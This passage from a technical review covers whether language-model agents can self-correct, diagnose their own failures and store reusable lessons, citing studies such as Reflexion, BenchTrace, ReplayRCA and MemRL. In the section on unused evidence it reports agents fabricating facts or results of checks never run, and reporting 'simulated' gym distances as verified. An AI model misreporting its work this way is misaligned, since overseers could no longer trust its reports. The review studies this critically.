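$$A_{\text{after}} = A_{\text{before}} + g - l$$

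where $g$ is the share of all questions on which it changes a wrong answer to a right one, and $l$ is the share on which it changes a right answer to a wrong one. If a grader stops the model whenever an answer is right, $l$ is zero and accuracy can't fall.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared self-correction with and without a grader that knew the correct answers. With the grader, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the grader but fell to 41.8% without it. Learning that a multiple-choice answer is wrong also rules out one option, so even a guess becomes more likely to succeed. GPT-4 changed its answers less often, but without the grader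 its accuracy in mathematics still dropped from 95.5% to 89%.

Huang and colleagues argue that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. *Self-Contrast* (2024) supports this with an analysis of reflections that failed to fix a wrong answer. The model's feedback on its own work was overconfident in 53.5% of these cases and highly inconsistent between evaluations in 45.3%.

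They also criticised two other common comparisons. The first is between methods that use different numbers of answers. When several copies of a model debated mathematics problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The second is between an answer to a poor prompt and a correction made with better instructions. In one writing task, moving those instructions into the first prompt raised the initial score to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

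Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the wider literature and similarly found that correction works when reliable feedback comes from outside the model, such as from running a program, or when developers use a large amount of data to train the model to correct itself. Prompting alone worked only in tasks that suit it unusually well, for example where the model can split its response into parts and check each one. They judged that Reflexion's games and programming tasks used feedback that an agent could realistically get. Its HotPotQA task, however, relied on comparing each response with the correct answer, and in practice anyone who already had that answer would not need the agent.

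*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) found that every kind of reflection it tested improved performance on exam questions, and that detailed explanations and instructions helped more than retrying without them. The researchers had removed the correct answer from these reflections, but indirect guidance toward it remained.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models can sometimes correct themselves without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers. The clearest gains were on a logic puzzle in which the model has to find true and false values that satisfy a formula, a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong during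 its review.

Other tasks gave smaller gains or none. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35% to 34.5%. If a grader had stopped it from changing correct answers, the same corrections would have raised its accuracy to 47.75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about 1 point on a set of expert-level questions, with 10.6% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. In a word game, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

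These results contradict the strongest reading of Huang and colleagues' title, but they do not address the argument about equal budgets. Stav and colleagues compared each reviewed answer with a single first answer and did not test whether the model would have gained as much from answering several times and taking a vote.

Models trained to reason at length may already correct some of their errors before they answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that even models without such training could recover within the same response. This could explain why a separate review adds less for the strongest models. However, *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that when small models, including reasoning models, tried to correct themselves, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy beyond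 some point. Harder questions may partly explain this, since they tend to produce both longer answers and more errors.

On open-ended tasks, a model can know that it failed and still repeat the mistake. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions that didn't copy existing ones. For each question that failed, the model explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, averaged over three kinds of reflection and a plain retry. But when a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way about 85% of the time. The figure for plain retries was 89%, so the models' advice did little to prevent repeated mistakes. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more than the others. Other language models graded the questions and agreed only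 moderately with human graders, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Reflecting during a run and after successes

With Reflexion, an agent draws lessons only after a run has failed. *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) proposes Sweet&Sour, which adds reflection on success. When the agent completes part of a task, a model describes what worked and what might apply more generally. The agent can use this description at its next step, and the software keeps it for later attempts.

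In ScienceWorld, GPT-4o averaged 36.0 points out of 100 without reflection, 45.3 with Reflexion and 54.6 with Sweet&Sour. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 20.5, 21.7 and 32.5. Reflexion barely helped the smaller model on average, and on one task about electrical conductivity it cut the score from 52.4 to 9.2. On another conductivity task, both methods lowered GPT-4o's score, from 89.7 without reflection to 75.1 with Reflexion and 67.3 with Sweet&Sour.

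Lippmann and colleagues then removed one kind of reflection at a time. GPT-4o scored 44.9 when it reflected only on failures and 42.3 when it reflected only on successes. They conclude that failures are more useful to reflect on, but their two smaller models did slightly better with successes alone. All three models did best when they reflected on both. After watching Reflexion start well on a genetics task and then get stuck, they hypothesize that an agent that reflects only on failures has no account of what had been going well before its first error.

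The method depends on detecting when part of a task is complete. ScienceWorld's partial scores indicate this, but a booking system or an online shop usually wouldn't, so the agent would have to judge its own progress.

### What a successful retry can't show

The note that the lamp is on desk 1, like the earlier note about which meeting room is free, helps only when the agent repeats the same task. A retry score can't show whether the agent wrote down a fact like this or a more general lesson, such as "check whether the tool you need is already in front of you".

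Some methods depend on the task being the same on each attempt. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, noticed that a model could repeat a mistake even with the correction in its context, or switch back and forth between actions that had already failed. Their software therefore replays the steps before the first mistake, forces the corrected action at that step, and disables clicks that have already failed there. This makes retries more reliable, but a correction such as "at step 4, click the second button" only makes sense if step 4 looks the same as before.

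The MiniWoB results from Bai and colleagues come a little closer to testing transfer, because the agent got a fresh example of the same kind of task on each attempt and couldn't just reuse the details. In WebShop it got the same request each time. Reflexion's results ranged from 1.3 points below plain retrying to 3.4 points above it in MiniWoB, and from 4 points below to 16 points above in WebShop. That might mean much of what the agents learned in WebShop was specific to one request. But plain retrying already solved more than 80% of the MiniWoB cases, which left less room for reflection to help.

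## Can an agent tell why it failed?

An agent often can't tell why it failed. Even when it is clear that a run failed, the model may attribute the failure to the wrong step or give the wrong reason for it. Diagnoses tend to improve when the model can compare the failed run with a successful one. The best way to check a suspected cause is to change one thing and run the task again.

### Forty steps and one label

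Suppose an agent has to book a room for twelve people on 3 November and invite them all. The run takes forty steps, and the outcome signal is the single word "failed". Five steps stand out in the transcript:

- Step 5: the agent opens a floor plan, which lists room C1 with twelve seats.
- Step 12: the booking system lists C1 with eight seats. The agent doesn't comment on this.
- Step 20: the agent books C1.
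- Step 33: one invitation bounces. The agent corrects the address and sends it again.
- Step 40: the agent reports that it has finished.

A model reflecting on this run could write "take room sizes from the booking system, not the floor plan", "check every address before sending invitations", or "don't book C1". All three lessons fit the transcript and the label. If the room was too small, the first lesson would help with many later bookings, while the second would add work without preventing anything. The third would fix a retry, but it would also keep the agent out of C1 when it needs a room for six.

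Working out which events caused a failure is the credit assignment problem, and it is especially hard for an agent that reflects on one run at a time. Reinforcement learning can average over thousands of runs, so if invitations bounce as often in successful runs as in failed ones, the credit and blame for them roughly cancel out. A model with a single transcript has to judge which of the unusual events in it contributed to the failure.

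Researchers usually define the cause of a failure as the decisive step, the earliest step at which one correct action would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people labelled this step. The runs come from multi-agent systems, where several models with different roles share a task. Sometimes no single correction is enough, so *FALAT* (2026) looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed. According to the same paper, models often mistake a later consequence for the cause. In the room example, a model might blame step 20, even though the agent took the wrong number from the floor plan at step 5.

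People also find it difficult to identify the step where an agent went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from the Who&When benchmark and considered the human label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several plans within one run, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so a low score on such a benchmark partly reflects uncertainty in the labels.

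### Reflections that state false causes

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for false diagnoses in old logs of Reflexion. In these logs, GPT-3.5 had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld chores, and it wrote at least one reflection on 50 of them. For each chore, Dixit and colleagues calculated a repetition rate:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections after the first}}$$

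A reflection counted as a near-copy if its text was at least 85% similar to an earlier one. On 16 of the 50 chores, the rate of near-copies was 0.5 or more. Dixit and colleagues call the agent's memory "frozen" in these cases.

None of the 121 reflections on these 16 chores named the object that the agent had to handle. In one case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The environment repeated the correct task at the start of every attempt, but the agent still pursued the wrong one.

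The mug case is clearly a false reflection, but the test is crude. A reflection such as "I should have opened the fridge first" could be correct without naming the mug, and one that names the mug could still blame the wrong step. The count also covers only the chores with the most repetitive reflections.

To test whether the reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 chores with an empty memory, allowing ten attempts at each. The agent solved two on the first attempt, which had taken it seven and eight attempts in the old logs, and never solved the other 14. They treat the two quick successes as causal evidence of harm, but this compares a few new runs with old ones on only two chores. The paper also contradicts itself about the original agent, which solved none of the 16 chores within ten attempts according to the text, but 12 of them according to the results table. If the table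 is right, the agent did far better with its poor reflections than with none.

The proposed remedy uses a short program, instead of the model, for part of the diagnosis. The program searches the transcript for repeated actions and for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens", then adds them to the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the correct object rose from 0 to 86%, which isn't surprising because the new prompt also states the task and tells the model to name the exact objects. With the remedy, the agent solved 3 of the 16 chores, compared with 2 when it had no memory. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object in every reflection without the remedy and also solved only 2. Stating the task correctly in a reflection is evidently much easier than working out why the attempt failed.

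### Does a correct diagnosis prevent the next mistake?

An agent can repeat a mistake because it diagnosed the failure badly, or because it didn't use a good diagnosis. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents' ability to diagnose failures separately from their ability to use a diagnosis. They collected 1,821 runs from six environments, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, text adventure games and group travel planning. Two language models marked the failures in each run, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the most serious failures.

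In the first test, a model had to judge whether a run had room for improvement, identify the steps at fault, and explain what went wrong in them. Before explaining, it received the correct list of faulty steps, so that a mistake in identifying them wouldn't affect its explanation.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judges whether the run could be better | 94.9% | 94.1% |
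| Overlap of its chosen steps with the annotated ones (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Names the right kind of failure | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Another model's score for its explanation (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Both models got all three answers right on fewer than 30% of runs. The high scores on the first question mean little, because every run in the dataset contained a failure, so a model could do well by always answering yes. Both models are from 2025, so current ones may do better.

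The second test measured whether an agent avoided a mistake after learning from an example of a similar one. The agent first processed a stored run that contained the example, sometimes followed by other runs without that mistake. Huang and colleagues then placed the agent in a new run, just before the point where the similar mistake had occurred.

For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the new mistake in 48.5% of cases after a fully correct reflection and 37.3% of the others. But finding the right steps was not enough. Agents whose reflections located the failure correctly avoided the mistake in 34.6% of cases, compared with 39.6% for the rest. Of the 745 reflections with the right location, 363 also had the right explanation. The avoidance rate for those with the right location and the wrong explanation must therefore have been about

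$$\frac{745 \times 0.346 - 363 \times 0.485}{745 - 363} \approx 0.21$$

So the agents did worst when they found the right step but misunderstood it. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a reflection can mislead the agent. In the room example, the agent might write "C1 was already taken", which identifies the right booking but would lead it to try another small room. The mix of tasks may explain some of the gap, since the figures combine six environments that differ in how easy failures are to locate, explain and avoid.

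Correct diagnosis is only loosely linked to later improvement. More than half of the fully correct reflections did not prevent the next mistake. GPT-4.1 diagnosed failures better than Qwen3-32B, but it didn't avoid them much more often in the two environments where both models ran as agents. The avoidance rate is approximate, because when a human and a model agreed on a case, the rule used to calculate the rate matched their judgment 82% of the time.

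### Was the evidence already there?

At step 12 of the room booking, the agent could see the correct number of seats but carried on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is common. The study examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems; 88 of the runs came from Who&When. The language model Claude annotated them, with a separate copy reading each transcript in full, recording where the error entered and looking for evidence against it. The researchers report no check of these records by independent human annotators, so the numbers below rest on one model's judgment.

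Half of the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. In the Who&When runs, the median gap between the error and the visible failure was about two thirds of the run. In 42% of the 95 runs, the agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In another 26%, it made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never ran. In 11%, it misread or dropped an observation.

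In 68 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

In 29 runs, something indicated that the work had gone wrong. Agents responded to some problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. These responses partly removed the error in 4 runs and never removed it completely. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the agents went wrong again in a different way.

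These figures can't show how often detection leads to repair in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that noticed its error and fully repaired it would usually have succeeded, so its run would not be in the study. Excluding successful runs also inflates the share of unused evidence.

Claude chose the same step as the human labels in Who&When in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier step in 37, and a later one in 11. The labels mark the decisive step, but Wang and colleagues were looking for the first error, which can come before it, so Claude's earlier answers don't necessarily contradict the labels.

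A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement, covered the full benchmark and showed that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25, most often the one that browsed the web. A model that used these labels to reflect on the runs might write advice about web searches, which wouldn't prevent the crash.

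### Comparing a failed run with a successful one

A second run can rule out some explanations. Suppose the agent tries the room booking again. It opens the same floor plan and one invitation bounces again, but this time the agent reads the seat numbers in the booking system, books a larger room and succeeds. The bounced invitation probably didn't cause the first failure, and the choice of room is now the most likely cause.

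*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into its reflection prompt. The model has to find the earliest decision at which the successful and failed runs diverged, and give the exact actions each run took. When all the runs failed, it can only hypothesise about the right approach. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly looks for the first action that contradicts a successful reference run. If the agent got stuck in a loop, the method marks the step where the agent entered it, because the repeated actions that follow are symptoms of the failure.

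*AgentFixer* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o diagnoses an agent's failure better when it can compare the failed run with a successful run of the same task. On AppWorld tasks, the comparison gave a better account of where and why the agent failed than the failed run alone for 12 of 26 pairs. The pairs came from only 13 tasks, so this evidence is encouraging but limited.

The first difference between two runs isn't always the cause. The agents might word their first search differently and get the same results, and a successful run by another model may differ at nearly every step. More runs help separate incidental differences from causes. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps a claimed cause only if the evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones, and also gathers counterexamples and alternative explanations. "Check every address" would fail that test if invitations also bounced in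 successful runs.

Requiring a quotation from the transcript is a weaker safeguard, because a quotation can prove that a step happened without proving that it mattered. Dixit and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model quote a failed step and the environment's reply before explaining the cause. The agent solved 2 of the 16 chores, the same number as with no memory.

### Testing a cause by changing one thing

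In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone labeling a failure from a finished transcript can't tell whether an event caused it or merely happened in the same run. They want researchers to return the agent to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause, and let it continue.

Ma and colleagues tested each diagnosis by editing an instruction or plan at the suspected point and rerunning everything after it. On two sets of tasks, this repaired 18% and 28% of failed runs. It confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the diagnoses and left the others unresolved. Sometimes several different edits could repair the same run, which is another reason not to expect one true cause.

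A successful rerun may also be luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They used 62 failed runs from a simulated back office for an online shop. A model read each run, knowing that it had failed, and proposed one replacement action at one step. The software restored the state before that step and carried out the new action, and the original agent continued from there. It did this five times, then five more times with the original action. The score is

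$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time even with a placebo, in which the software replayed the original action at a random step. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 recent models, improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo did, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest-scoring, by 32.3 points more. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

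In one failed run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found that an email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models disagreed about what to change.

| Proposed change | Models proposing it | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Send a different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
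| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The refund change was based on a plausible diagnosis but made things worse. Correcting the email and looking up the right order both helped, but the first might teach an agent to check its emails, and the second to check the order before writing an email. The test can confirm that a change repairs this run, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not address the earliest cause of the failure.

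Agreement between models was a poor substitute for the causal repair test. GPT-6 Astra chose the step favoured by the other models most often, in 87% of cases, but ranked eighth in causal repair. The results are also weak evidence of how well an agent diagnoses its own failures, because the models were diagnosing runs by smaller models. An agent that failed because it didn't know something may still not know it when it reflects.

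Restoring an earlier state exactly is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies matched one another but behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots omitted the position in the random number sequence, and saving it fixed the problem. The final outcomes were the same in every case, but the test used a fixed sequence of correct actions, so a language model might have reacted differently.

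Like retries, reruns are often impossible outside a simulation. *CausalFlow* (2026) tests repairs to code and mathematics by rerunning them, but for web browsing it has a model predict whether the repair would have worked, which is another untested judgement. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses reruns to label failed runs, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them to diagnose new failures from their transcripts.

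*Beyond Skill Evolution* describes a test that takes less work because it repeats only one decision. Developers keep the earlier steps fixed, edit only the context at that point, and compare the model's new responses with its old ones. For the room booking, they could add "C1 has eight seats" just before step 20 and, without making another reservation, see whether the agent still tries to book C1. If it chooses a larger room, they know the reminder changes the decision, but not whether the rest of the task would have succeeded.

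## How are lessons stored and reused on other tasks?

Most systems store lessons as short pieces of text and retrieve them for similar tasks. On benchmarks, this usually raises success rates by several percentage points. The systems differ mainly in how they find the right lesson and how they handle lessons that turn out to be wrong.

### A lesson about moving a meeting

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent reusing a lesson on a different task. In Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools, the agent failed to reschedule a calendar event because it created a new event and left the old one in place.

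After each task, a model reads the transcript and the outcome, which is only "success" or "failure". It then writes a short analysis and a guideline consisting of a trigger and an action. In one calendar task, the trigger was any instruction to reschedule or move an event. The action was to edit the event or, if the calendar didn't allow that, to create a new one, delete the original and check the result. The model is instructed to avoid vague advice such as "I should be more careful with files."

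In a later task, the agent had to replace next month's wine tastings with a different event if anyone over 45 was attending. The request didn't mention rescheduling, but the agent received the lesson and cited it in its written reasoning. It created each new event, then deleted the old one. But the request told it to delete the old events, so it might have done this without the lesson.

Another example shows that a useful lesson can come from a doubtful diagnosis. The agent had to order a craft kit, move a dinner, email the guests and remove some saved properties. It first gave the email tool the guests' names instead of their addresses, got an error, looked up the addresses and sent the email successfully. The analysis still attributed the failure of the whole task to the first call. Like the bounced invitation in the room booking, this error may not have affected the outcome. Looking up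 addresses first is good advice, but it won't prevent the next failure if the real mistake was in the craft kit order or the list of properties.

### Rule lists, strategies and playbooks

The simplest way to reuse lessons is to keep them all in one list and give the agent the whole list for every task. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent practised on training tasks and used Reflexion to retry the ones it failed. GPT-4 then compared a failed run with a successful run on the same task, or looked for patterns shared by successful runs on different tasks. After each comparison, it could add a rule to the list, or edit, upvote or downvote an existing one.

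A new rule starts with a count of 2. An upvote or an edit adds 1, a downvote subtracts 1, and the software deletes the rule when its count reaches 0. A new rule about deleting the original event would disappear after two downvotes in a row. Zhao and colleagues chose this system because even successful runs can contain poor decisions, so a single comparison may produce a bad rule.

The votes are only a model's opinion of the rules, based on transcripts, and don't measure whether the agent does better with a rule than without it. The prompt also asks the model to downvote duplicates, so a correct rule can lose votes because it resembles another one. During testing, the agent gets one attempt at each task, with the full list of rules and the most similar successful runs in its context. Including the full list ensures that no relevant rule is left out, but the context grows with every rule. Zhao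 and colleagues suggested retrieving only some of the rules once the list became long.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons as separate items. Each has a title, a one-sentence description, and content that explains the strategy or the mistake to avoid. The agent works through a series of tasks, starting with an empty memory. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. Each run can produce several items, which are strategies if the run succeeded and warnings if it failed. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

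On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps. Storing raw runs improved the same models by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, and storing routines from successful runs changed their results by −0.9 to +3.6 points. Running each task five times and comparing the runs before writing lessons raised the success rate by another 2.4 to 3 points but required much more computing.

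ReasoningBank only adds lessons to its memory, so a wrong one stays there. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept the memory updates simple so that their results would reflect the content of the lessons.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduces ACE, which keeps lessons in a growing "playbook". A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector extracts lessons from successes and errors, and a Curator turns them into short entries. Ordinary software then merges these entries into the playbook without a language model. These small additions leave the rest of the text unchanged, whereas a model that rewrote the entire playbook after every task could easily drop old lessons or make them vaguer.

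*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that a newer method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many runs. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens (words or parts of words) depending on the task, so there may be no single best size for a playbook.

Another option is to merge specific lessons into more general ones. *MetaReflection* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learned to include a person's profession when searching Wikipedia. If a later reflection recommends including a film's release date, a model can combine the two into advice to add identifying details to any search. This advice may be too vague for a weaker model to apply, so the method tests each new set of instructions on a small batch of tasks and returns to the old set if the new one does worse. This checks the lessons more directly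 than ExpeL's votes do, but with so few tasks, the better result can be due to chance.

### Finding the right lesson

Gaia2 is a good test of transfer because its tasks take place in separate "universes" that have the same apps and tools but different contacts, files and events. A lesson that only records a fact from one universe is useless in another. Allard and colleagues collected lessons from 244 tasks in eight universes, then tested the agent in two others on 48 execution tasks (carrying out several actions) and 28 search tasks (finding information).

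The agent used GPT-5 mini. For each new task, the larger GPT-5.2 read the stored lessons and chose 20. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, with three runs per task.

| What the agent receives | Execution | Search | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 43.1 | 53.6 | 48.3 |
| Raw records of earlier runs | 41.7 | 51.2 | 46.4 |
| ExpeL's rules and example runs | 45.8 | 56.0 | 50.9 |
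| Randomly chosen lessons | 44.4 | 63.1 | 53.8 |
| Lessons from the most similar tasks | 50.7 | 56.0 | 53.3 |
| Lessons chosen by GPT-5.2 | 51.4 | 60.7 | 56.1 |
| The same, from failures only | 50.0 | 67.9 | 58.9 |
| The same, from successes only | 52.1 | 47.6 | 49.9 |

Raw records did slightly worse than no memory. Lessons also did better than records from the same number of earlier tasks, by 5.5 points on execution with about 20 tasks and by 23.8 points on search with 40. At that size, the records may have been too long for the model to use well. Gaia2 records are also full of names and dates from other universes. By contrast, the retrieved runs that helped in Ferraz and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments were expert runs at similar chores, which the agent could follow closely.

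The best way to search for lessons depends on what makes them relevant. Comparing task descriptions finds tasks that use the same apps, but a similar mistake can happen in a task that sounds different. GPT-5.2 could also read the lessons, and its choices led to scores 2.8 points higher on average. Adding more randomly chosen lessons was a poor substitute for finding relevant ones, because performance peaked at around 40 to 60 lessons and then fell.

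Some details of the experiment favour the method. GPT-5.2, a stronger model than the agent's own, chose the lessons, so an agent that chose its own might do worse. Allard and colleagues also compared different numbers of lessons on the same tasks they used for the final results, and 20 gave the best score. With 1 to 10 lessons, the average was between 49.4% and 53.8%, still better than with no lessons. ExpeL learned from only 76 training tasks, so the comparison with it isn't equal.

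The lessons mostly made the agent more reliable. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 points on execution and 10.6 on search, while the share it solved at least once rose by less. This suggests the lessons helped more with tasks the agent could already do some of the time than with tasks it couldn't do before.

A correct lesson helps only if the model uses it. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, gave models critiques of individual examples along with general guidance distilled from them. This improved accuracy on classification tasks by 8.1 points on average over using no examples, and by 4.6 points over retrieving labelled examples without critiques. The benefit varied a lot between models and subjects. To help explain this, Hassell and colleagues measured each model's "suggestibility", or how receptive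 it is to reasoning placed in its context. A highly suggestible model is presumably also more likely to follow a bad lesson.

### Do failures or successes teach more?

In Gaia2, lessons from failures helped more than lessons from successes, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the search tasks. There, 57 of 84 runs succeeded with lessons from failures, compared with 40 with lessons from successes and 45 with no lessons. On the execution tasks, lessons from failures and successes practically tied, with 72 and 75 successful runs out of 144, and both did better than the 62 without lessons. The agent's success rates on the source tasks imply about 126 lessons from failures and 118 from successes, a difference too small to explain the search result.

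Allard and colleagues suggest that failures help with search by ruling out ineffective strategies, while successes help with execution by providing sequences of actions that work. This is plausible, but 28 search tasks are too few to establish it. They recommend using both kinds of lesson when the mix of future tasks is unknown, even though lessons from failures alone had the highest average.

In other experiments, neither successes nor failures were consistently more useful. In Lippmann and colleagues' ScienceWorld tests, which helped more depended on the model, and using both worked best. ReasoningBank, which uses both, did better than a memory built only from successful routines. But the two systems also write and organise their memories differently, so this doesn't show how much the failures contributed.

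### Scoring lessons by their results

An agent can track what happens when it uses a lesson, instead of asking a model whether the lesson looks useful. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory a usefulness score, $Q$, and adjusts the score after every task.

Each memory contains a description of the original task, an account of what the agent did or learned, and the score. When a new task arrives, the software first makes a shortlist of up to ten memories from sufficiently similar tasks. It then ranks them by

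$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{s} + \lambda\,\hat{Q}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the similarity between the new task and the original one, and $\hat{Q}$ is the usefulness score. The hats mean that the software has converted both numbers to a common scale, as standard deviations above or below the average. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so similarity and usefulness count equally. The agent receives the five memories with the highest scores. On two of the benchmarks, the software instead picks three memories from a shortlist of five.

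After the task, every memory that the agent received gets an update:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The reward $r$ runs from −1 for failure to 1 for success, and $\alpha$ controls how far the score moves. Zhang and colleagues start each score at 0 and set $\alpha$ to 0.3. Suppose the agent receives the lesson about rescheduling for the first time and succeeds. The new score is

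$$0 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0) = 0.3$$

A second success raises the lesson's score from 0.3 to $0.3 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.51$. If the agent then fails a task, the score falls to $0.51 + 0.3 \times (-1 - 0.51) = 0.057$, so one failure cancels nearly all the credit from two successes.

This makes the score quick to adapt but noisy. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it has the lesson, the score will average 0.6 in the long run. Zhang and colleagues prove that the variance of the score settles at no more than $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times the variance of the reward, assuming the mix of tasks stays the same. Here that gives a standard deviation of about 0.34, so the score could easily be 0.3 or 0.9 at any moment.

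A more serious problem is that $Q$ measures how often the agent succeeds when it has the memory, not how much the memory helps. A useless note that is often retrieved for easy tasks will get a high score. All the memories in the context also receive the same reward, so a useless one can be rewarded for another's contribution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with shared rewards.

One of their examples suggests that a memory can score highly even when its diagnosis is poor. After the agent failed to set up a user account and some folders, the model named the commands' empty output as the "root cause", but also said that empty output indicated success. That can't explain why the task failed. Yet the agent succeeded in 44 of the 48 tasks in which it received this memory. The attached advice to check each command's result may have helped, or the tasks may have been easy. Withholding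 a memory some of the time and comparing the results would help distinguish these possibilities, as the placebo did in Canale and Soulis's tests of diagnoses.

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested MemRL by repeating the same tasks ten times, which measures retries as much as transfer. In three of their six examples of useful failure lessons, the agent was repeating the task that had produced the lesson. They also tested MemRL on new tasks from four sets, covering programming, operating systems, databases and ALFWorld. The average success rate was 70.9% without memory, 76.5% with an ordinary similarity search, and 79.4% with MemRL. Most of the improvement came from having a memory, and MemRL's scores added about 3 points. In ALFWorld, the difference between the similarity search and MemRL was only 4 of 140 tasks.

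The simplest explanation for Zhang and colleagues' most striking result is that one model reused another's answers, so it probably doesn't show transfer. They gave Qwen3-235B a memory that Gemini 3 Pro had built on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, and Qwen's score rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. They attribute the rise to general problem-solving patterns, but the memory included solutions to questions from the same exam, and they attribute Gemini's own improvement on it to memorising solutions.

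### Turning old cases into new warnings

The systems above give the agent a lesson in the same form they stored it. *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, October 2026) instead trains a model to read old cases and write warnings for the current task. This combines a store of past failures with an update to a model's weights.

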